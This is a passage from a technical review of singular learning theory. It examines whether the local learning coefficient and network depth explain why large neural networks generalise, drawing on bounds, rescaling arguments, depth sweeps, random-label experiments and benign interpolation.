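with probability at least 1 − exp(−nη²/(2B²)). Here λ is the local learning coefficient at w₀, and B is the largest loss on any example near w₀. The constant A limits how fast the loss on one example can change in the curved directions, and C depends on second derivatives in the flat ones. The theorem assumes a realisable true function and an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks.

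The proof bounds a covering number, which is the number of balls of radius τ that it takes to cover all the loss functions near w₀. This number is at most

(1 + 2A/(τ − ρ))^(2λ),

where ρ is proportional to δ². Near w₀, the network therefore behaves like a model with 2λ parameters, provided that τ is larger than ρ. The flat directions drop out of the count because a move of length δ along them changes the loss on any example by an amount of order δ² at most. That change reappears as the term Cδ², which does not shrink as n grows.

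The constants make the bound too loose for practical use. The proof's construction makes A at least 1 and C at least 16. With A = B = 1, λ = 1,000 and 50,000 examples, the term containing λ is 19.2, although the loss cannot exceed 1. That term drops below 1 only with more than 18 million examples. For comparison, the Bayesian formula λ/n gives 0.02 with 50,000 examples.

The distance δ must also be very small, at most 0.025 to keep Cδ² below 0.01. In a network with a million weights, a typical deviation of 0.000025 per weight reaches that limit. The proof also requires the excess loss near w₀ to stay below a quarter of the Hessian's smallest positive eigenvalue, which can be tiny in trained networks.

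The bound gives no evidence that depth helps by lowering λ. λ enters the proof only because 2λ is at least the rank of the Hessian, and using the rank directly gives a tighter bound. In the deep linear networks of width 100 with a true map of rank 10, λ falls from 3,987.5 to 2,997.5 as the number of matrices rises from two to 90, which lowers the term containing it by 13%. Replacing 2λ with the Hessian's rank, 1,900, makes the term about half as large at two matrices and keeps it the same at every depth, if A and B do not change.

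Muta and Imaizumi apply the bound to trained networks by assuming that training ends within δ of w₀. They do not show that training ends there, or that it is more likely to reach minima where λ is small. The theorem's probability guarantee also applies to a w₀ chosen before seeing the data. If different datasets lead training to different minima, the guarantee has to hold for all of those minima at once, which would increase the bound.

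### Rescaling and sharpness

An older idea is that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones, where the loss rises steeply. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that common measures of sharpness cannot explain generalisation on their own. Rescaling adjacent layers of a ReLU network can make the largest Hessian eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing the function. The same is true of the two-weight network f(x) = abx. The weights (2, 3) and (0.01, 600) both compute 6x, but the non-zero eigenvalue is 13 at the first setting and about 360,000 at the second.

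Measuring flatness by volume at a fixed tolerance does not solve the problem. Dinh and colleagues prove that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, every minimum where neither layer is zero belongs to a connected region of infinite volume whose loss is within the tolerance. By that measure, all such minima are equally flat. (Singular learning theory avoids infinite volumes by restricting the weights to a bounded region or by using a prior.)

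Rescaling does not change the learning coefficient, and Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of variables does. Near a given setting, such a change multiplies every volume by a factor between two positive constants. This can change the constant c in the volume law but not the exponent, so λ is 1/2 at both (2, 3) and (0.01, 600). They stress that the result depends on taking the limit, since the volume at any fixed tolerance does change.

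However, a broader version of the argument against sharpness also applies to the local λ. The two-matrix linear network of width 100 has solutions with local λ values of 5,000 and 3,987.5 that compute the same map, so they have the same test error. Their λ values can differ because no smooth change of variables that preserves the loss connects them. A network's test error therefore can't be a function of its local λ alone. At most, λ affects which functions a learner is likely to end up with, and this effect depends on how the learner searches.

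### Whether gradient descent favours a small λ

Bayesian learning strongly favours a small learning coefficient λ. If two regions fit the data equally well and their coefficients differ by 1, the posterior odds for the region with the lower λ grow in proportion to the sample size n. Levine (September 2026) calls it "a central open question" whether this geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

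There are reasons to expect stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small batches, to behave somewhat like Bayesian updating. Levine mentions that Khan and Rue derived it as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. Skalse considers the two similar enough in experiments that the difference is not a serious objection to the theory. Another contributor to the same discussion disagreed, citing networks that memorise their training data when a solution that generalises is available.

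Deep linear networks show that the answer can depend on the starting weights. Levine gives the equations for gradient descent with very small steps. For two matrices, they imply that

W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ

never changes during training, where ᵀ marks a transposed matrix. Take width 100 and a true map of rank 10. If the difference starts at zero and training reaches a perfect fit, both matrices end with rank 10 and the local λ is 3,987.5, the lowest possible. Suppose instead that W1 starts as a large multiple of the identity matrix and W2 starts near zero. W1 then stays invertible throughout, and a perfect fit has a local λ of 5,000. The network, the data and the training method are the same in both cases, so gradient descent has no general preference for the lower value here. Weight decay would create one, because it makes the difference between the matrices shrink towards zero.

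Levine proposes starting a general theory with deep linear networks. When their weights start small, these networks learn the strongest directions of the true map first, with long plateaus between sudden drops in the loss. On a plateau, the network is near a saddle, where the loss still falls in some directions, so the usual definition of the local λ does not apply. The open problem is to find a suitable replacement, and then to prove or refute that this replacement rises each time the loss drops.

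For nonlinear networks, the evidence comes from experiments. In some of these, ResNet18 had lower estimates of λ under the training settings that gave higher test accuracy. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tracked λ during grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, begins to predict new ones correctly. Their networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their inputs, and learned to add whole numbers modulo 53.

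Averaged over 100 runs, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed sharply, while training accuracy barely changed. An estimate of the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues followed a similar curve at first. Once the networks had generalised, that sum began to rise while the estimated λ kept falling, so the estimated λ did not measure curvature alone.

This is what we would expect if training moved from a memorising solution with a high λ to a generalising one with a lower λ. But the networks also used weight decay, which may have both lowered λ and improved accuracy. The exact formulas in the same paper do not settle the matter, because their values for the two solutions are not comparable. At these sizes they give a λ of 80,896 for a typical generalising solution and at most 27,136 for the memorising one, the reverse of the expected order, but the second figure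 is calculated with the input weights frozen. Cullen and colleagues also caution that trained networks may have a lower λ than the formula for typical solutions gives.

They also found that, for a fixed task, the final estimate of λ grew in proportion to the width of the hidden layer, although networks of every width eventually generalised. So λ fell as predictions improved within a training run, but wider networks still generalised despite their larger λ. Their experiments did not vary depth. They write that a complete theoretical connection between the posterior's preference for small λ and gradient-based training "remains open".

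## Depth and other explanations of why large networks do not overfit

If depth protected networks from overfitting, deeper networks would predict new data better than shallower ones that fit the training data equally well. Experiments do not consistently show this. Large networks also generalise for reasons that do not depend on depth, and only some of these are related to a low learning coefficient λ.

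### Depth sweeps at equal training loss

Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, trained residual networks with 10 to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. They kept the width fixed within each series of networks and trained each network until it fitted the training set almost perfectly. At all three main widths, test loss fell and then rose as they added layers. Adding width at a fixed depth lowered test loss.

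The rise also appeared in convolutional networks without skip connections and in infinitely wide convolutional networks. Training an infinitely wide network reduces to regression with a fixed kernel (a measure of similarity between inputs), so neither random starting weights nor optimisation difficulties can be the cause. Nichani and colleagues point out that the well-known studies in which depth kept improving test loss did not train the networks to near-zero loss.

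Part of the rise seen in the residual networks may be due to where the extra layers were placed. These networks have four stages, and every layer added beyond a depth of 30 went into the third. In a separate comparison, adding layers to the third stage gave a higher test loss than adding them to the first.

For convolutional networks with skip connections, Nagayasu and Watanabe's upper bound on λ does not depend on the number of surplus layers. Their theorem does not cover batch normalisation, which these networks use to standardise the values inside each layer. If the bound still holds here, λ/n cannot keep growing with depth, so the later rise in test loss needs another explanation.

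Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, separated the effect of depth from the effect of gradient descent. They drew weights at random and kept only the networks that classified every training image correctly, which are exact samples from a Bayesian posterior. They compared these samples with networks that gradient descent had trained to the same standard. Random drawing takes so much computation that they could use at most 32 training images from two classes.

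In all three architectures tested, the randomly drawn networks predicted worse as depth increased, while the trained networks either got worse or stayed about the same. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training labels by chance. The negative logarithm of that probability is the free energy, so depth raised the free energy in these experiments, the opposite of what the conjecture would suggest.

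But λ describes how the free energy grows when n is large, and 32 examples are too few to show that. Peleg and Hein speculate that deeper networks would do better with enough data, even under random sampling, and they do not conclude that depth is harmful in general.

### Depth sweeps in transformers

Recent sweeps of language models mostly favour an intermediate depth. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) compared transformers of similar size but different shapes:

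| Parameters | Shallower model | Loss | Deeper model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24 layers, 1,792 wide | 2.821 | 80 layers, 1,024 wide | 2.978 |
| 3 billion | 40 layers, 2,432 wide | 2.519 | 72 layers, 1,792 wide | 2.681 |
| 7 billion | 32 layers, 4,096 wide | 2.298 | 64 layers, 2,816 wide | 2.417 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, but the differences are more than ten times the estimated standard errors. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) found the same pattern at smaller sizes, with depths from 16 to 64 layers. The standard transformer did best at 24 layers, and its validation loss at 64 layers was higher by 0.076 with 374 million parameters and by 0.035 with 778 million.

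Having too few layers also hurts performance. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a 36-layer model consistently beat a wider 9-layer model with the same 1.01 billion non-embedding parameters. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) trained transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers on problems that require several steps of reasoning. The deeper ones often did better on new problems like those in training, but none could handle problems with more steps than the training problems.

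These sweeps provide little evidence about overfitting. Language models are usually trained on each piece of text about once, so their training and validation losses stay close together, and a higher validation loss mainly means that the model has learned less. The sweeps hold the number of parameters fixed, so the deeper models are narrower. They provide only indirect evidence for or against the fixed-budget claim, because nobody measured λ.

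### What random labels rule out

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained the same architectures on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and with random ones. The results without weight decay or other explicit regularisation were:

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
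|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

With ten classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The Inception network has the same layers and the same redundant weights in both experiments, yet it generalises in one and only memorises in the other. An explanation based only on architecture, such as "deep networks have many redundant weights", predicts the same result for both, so it must be wrong about one. In the table's small depth comparison, two more hidden layers raised the fully connected network's test accuracy by less than two percentage points, far less than the gain from using convolutions.

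It would be wrong to reply that gradient descent can reach only a small, simple part of what the architecture can compute. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the training error on random labels would then be high, and it is not.

λ avoids this problem because it depends on the true function as well as the network. But it does so in a way that is easy to misread. If each label is an independent random draw, the true distribution gives every class a probability of 10% for every image. A network can match this by ignoring the image, which leaves most of its weights free, so λ may be even smaller than for the true labels. A Bayesian learner with enough data would learn to predict 10% for each class. Its accuracy would be poor because the labels are unpredictable, and λ/n measures only the error beyond that.

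Suppose instead that every possible image has its own fixed, randomly chosen label. The true function is then an enormous lookup table. If the network could compute it at all, λ would probably be very large. Yet the 50,000 training examples could be the same in both cases. λ therefore depends on an assumption about the images outside the training set, which we cannot verify from the training set alone.

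The free energy requires no such assumption. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes, and their probabilities under any Bayesian model sum to 1. The average probability of a labelling is therefore 10^−50,000, and random labels have an expected free energy of at least 50,000 × log 10, or about 115,000, whatever the architecture. If the true labels were free of noise and λ were 1,000, the leading term of their free energy, λ log n, would be about 10,800. The difference comes from how well the network suits the labels, and depth helps only if it improves that match.

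Other measures that depend on the data also distinguish the two cases. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) replaced growing shares of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones while keeping the network the same size. The local effective dimension, a complexity measure based on the Fisher information, rose with the test error.

But a small λ does not prevent memorisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues recall a standard example, the one-parameter model sin(αx). For suitably chosen inputs, α can be set to give the right signs for any sequence of positive and negative labels, however long. If the model is trained as a regression with normal noise, λ is only 1/2, because the loss is quadratic around the true α. λ measures how easily a Bayesian learner can find the true function, but not how many false functions the model could fit.

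### Depth and hierarchical functions

Depth may help because many real tasks have parts that combine into larger parts, and a deep network can build these up one layer at a time. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, prove a result of this kind. Their inputs are strings of numbers that are each 1 or −1. With eight inputs, the function to learn is a weighted sum of

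- the products of neighbouring pairs, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈;
- the products of fours, x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈;
- the product of all eight inputs.

The weights give each of these levels the same share of the variance. A deep network can learn the pairs in one layer, multiply pairs to get the fours in the next, and so on. Doubling the number of inputs adds only one layer. Ren and colleagues prove that such a network can learn the function with numbers of examples and training steps that grow only polynomially with the number of inputs.

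As the number of inputs grows, a network of fixed depth eventually fails to approximate the function. With smooth activations, limited weights and polynomial width, its root-mean-square error stays above 1/4, when the function has a root-mean-square size of 1. This is because such a network behaves almost like a low-degree polynomial, while much of the function consists of products of very many inputs. Most earlier depth separation results showed only that a deep network could represent a function efficiently, but this one also shows that a deep network can learn the function. However, the training method uses coordinate descent on one layer at a time, and the lower bound does not cover ReLU.

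For these functions, depth helps because the shallow network cannot come close to the true function, so its lowest possible loss L₀ is too high. This benefit is unrelated to λ. When both networks can compute the function, the two explanations may coincide. In the earlier sawtooth example, repeated folding gave the deep network a much shorter description of the function, which made its λ more than 30 times smaller than the shallow network's.

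Linear networks make it possible to tell the explanations apart, because a product of wide matrices computes the same maps as a single matrix. If depth helped only by making hierarchical functions easier to represent, adding matrices would have no effect. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) tested random sampling on matrix factorisation, which fits a product of matrices to partial measurements of an unknown matrix. The randomly drawn solutions generalised better as more matrices were added, and approached the performance of gradient descent. As the matrices became wider, the solutions generalised worse, until they were no better than chance.

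λ changes in the same directions when the unknown matrix has low rank. In the earlier example of a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 10, extra matrices of the same size lower λ, while widening a single hidden layer from ten units to 190 raises it from 950 to 5,000. This is some of the best evidence for the conjecture, though in a setting that favours it. λ may also not be the whole cause, since a random product of many matrices tends to be close to low rank, and that helps even at sample sizes where λ does not yet describe the error.

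### The preferences of gradient descent

When a network can fit its training data in many ways, gradient descent favours some fits over others. The simplest case is linear regression with more features than examples. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero remain a linear combination of those inputs. Only one perfect fit has this form, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

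Peleg and Hein's experiments are good evidence that such preferences matter in nonlinear networks. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, randomly drawn networks that fitted all 16 had an average test accuracy of 82.8%, while networks trained by gradient descent from a standard initialisation reached 96.3%. Starting gradient descent from a randomly drawn network that already fitted every image still improved test accuracy in almost all cases. Wider networks did better only when trained by gradient descent. They also left a larger margin between the training images and the boundary separating the classes.

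This explanation competes with a low λ. Both groups of networks have the same architecture and learn the same task, so they share the same global λ, which cannot account for a gap of more than 13 percentage points. The starting weights also mattered. When Peleg and Hein initialised them uniformly between −1 and 1, gradient descent reached only 83.6%, hardly better than random drawing.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy in networks with binary weights. Across several architectures and datasets, the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. If this holds for ordinary networks, the volume of good weight settings could explain more of their performance at realistic dataset sizes than the experiments with 16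 images suggest.

Small norm and low λ are different properties, as a regression with two weights shows. If the only training example has features (1, 1) and output 2, gradient descent from zero finds the smallest-norm fit, which has weights (1, 1), so each feature contributes 1 to the prediction. Recording the second feature in units ten times smaller changes the example to (1, 10). In the new smallest-norm fit, the second feature contributes 1.98 and the first only 0.02. The change of units therefore alters the predictions for new examples, but λ is 1 in both versions.

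In deep linear networks, the two can coincide, because gradient descent from very small weights tends towards the low-rank solutions that have the lowest local λ. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) explains that random labels take longer to fit because these networks learn the strongest directions first. Real labels have a few strong patterns that the network can learn early, but randomising the labels spreads the same variation over many weak ones.

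### What random weights compute

Random weights produce some functions more often than others. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves this for a single neuron with seven binary inputs. Under random weights, the number of the 128 possible input combinations that the neuron classifies as 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127. The function that classifies every combination as 0 therefore has probability 1/128, which is also the total probability of all the functions that classify exactly 64 combinations as 1.

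They also prove that in very wide networks, this preference for unbalanced functions grows stronger with each added ReLU layer. So depth changes the prior over functions, but not always helpfully. Peleg and Hein interpret deeper networks' lower chance of fitting the labels as a sign that these networks compute more complex functions. Given the theorem, another possible reason is that a deep random network puts nearly all images into the same class, which makes it unlikely to fit a training set with two classes.

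Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether a preference for simple functions affects generalisation. They trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and measured the error on the other 64. Larger random starting weights weakened the preference, and the networks then did much worse on simple target functions. All the networks did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random from the 2^64 functions fitting the training data did no better than chance.

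These experiments separate the effect of the prior from that of λ. The networks had the same depth and learned the same functions, and λ does not depend on the spread of the prior as long as the prior gives some probability to weights near the best solutions, so the difference in error must have another source. The effect of depth also depends on the activation function. Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, notes that the preference for simple functions fades with depth in tanh networks with large random weights, whereas ReLU networks have no such regime.

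Even so, this explanation and a low λ partly describe the same effect. The probability of a function under random weights is the prior-weighted volume of the weights that compute it, and λ is the exponent in the law for such volumes. The two differ most clearly in classification on a finite set of inputs. The weights that classify every input correctly usually fill a region of positive volume, so the volume does not shrink to zero with the tolerance. If the loss is the share of misclassified inputs, λ is then 0 for both simple and complex functions. Simple functions have larger regions, which increases the constant c in the volume law without changing λ.

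The free energy includes both. Louis bounds the error of a Bayesian classifier by roughly the free energy divided by the number of examples. Earlier work found that this bound tracks the rise in error as more labels are randomised, even for networks trained by gradient descent. In the thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) finds that gradient-based training approximates Bayesian inference in wide networks, but that the approximation breaks down when networks learn new internal features.

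Direct estimates of volume also fit this account. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) found smaller volumes around networks that overfit than around networks that generalised. For transformers, *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) relates the volume of exact solutions to performance on longer inputs, but its theory covers only one-layer models. It cautions that the results could differ for deeper transformers, because two-layer transformers can solve some problems with far fewer parameters.

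A preference for simplicity does not guarantee good predictions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that whether a function counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it, and that no theorem links the simplicity of an individual function to its test error. A theorem does link λ to test error, but only for Bayesian learners with enough data, and Skalse's objection that the prior must suit the task also applies here.

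### Harmless interpolation

Models without depth can also fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. Zhang and colleagues found this for kernel methods on small datasets, without regularisation. In a related pattern called double descent, test error falls and then rises as a model grows, peaks where the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again.

Linear regression shows how extra parameters can make noise less harmful. Suppose there are 100 examples, the features are independent normal variables with unit variance, and the noise has variance 1. Above 100 features, take the perfect fit with the smallest norm. Standard formulas, one of which Nichani and colleagues derive for their own analysis, then give:

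| Features | λ | Squared test error due to noise | Share of the signal missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 90 | 45 | 10 | 0% |
| 110 | 55 | 11 | 9% |
| 200 | 100 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

Beyond 100 features, the damage from noise shrinks because the fit spreads the noise over many weights, each with little effect on a new example. λ keeps rising throughout, because linear regression is a regular model. Low λ is therefore not necessary for harmless interpolation. (The λ/n law does not apply to the lower rows, because it needs many more examples than features.)

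The last column shows that with 10,000 equally strong features, the fit misses 99% of the signal as well as nearly all of the noise. Interpolation is harmless only if the signal lies mostly in a few directions that the model weights strongly, while many weak directions absorb the noise.

Some of the second descent may come from how one measures model size. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Curth and colleagues, who found that for several methods other than deep learning, test error follows the usual U-shaped curve when plotted against an effective number of parameters instead of the raw count. The reason for replacing d/2 with λ is similar, but in linear regression λ equals d/2, so the replacement would not remove the second descent there.

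Depth can still affect this kind of model by changing which directions it weights strongly. Nichani and colleagues derived this effect for infinitely wide linear convolutional networks that average over the image before producing an output. With few layers, the kernel mostly averages over large areas of the image. With very many layers, it treats each pixel separately. At an intermediate depth, it combines nearby pixels over roughly the distances that matter for recognising objects.

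They tested this type of kernel on handwritten zeros and ones, with ten training images in each trial. Test loss again fell and then rose with depth, and was lowest at about the depth where the kernel best matched the true function. λ does not explain this result, because at every depth λ for the regression is half the number of independent directions in the images, as long as the kernel gives every direction some weight.
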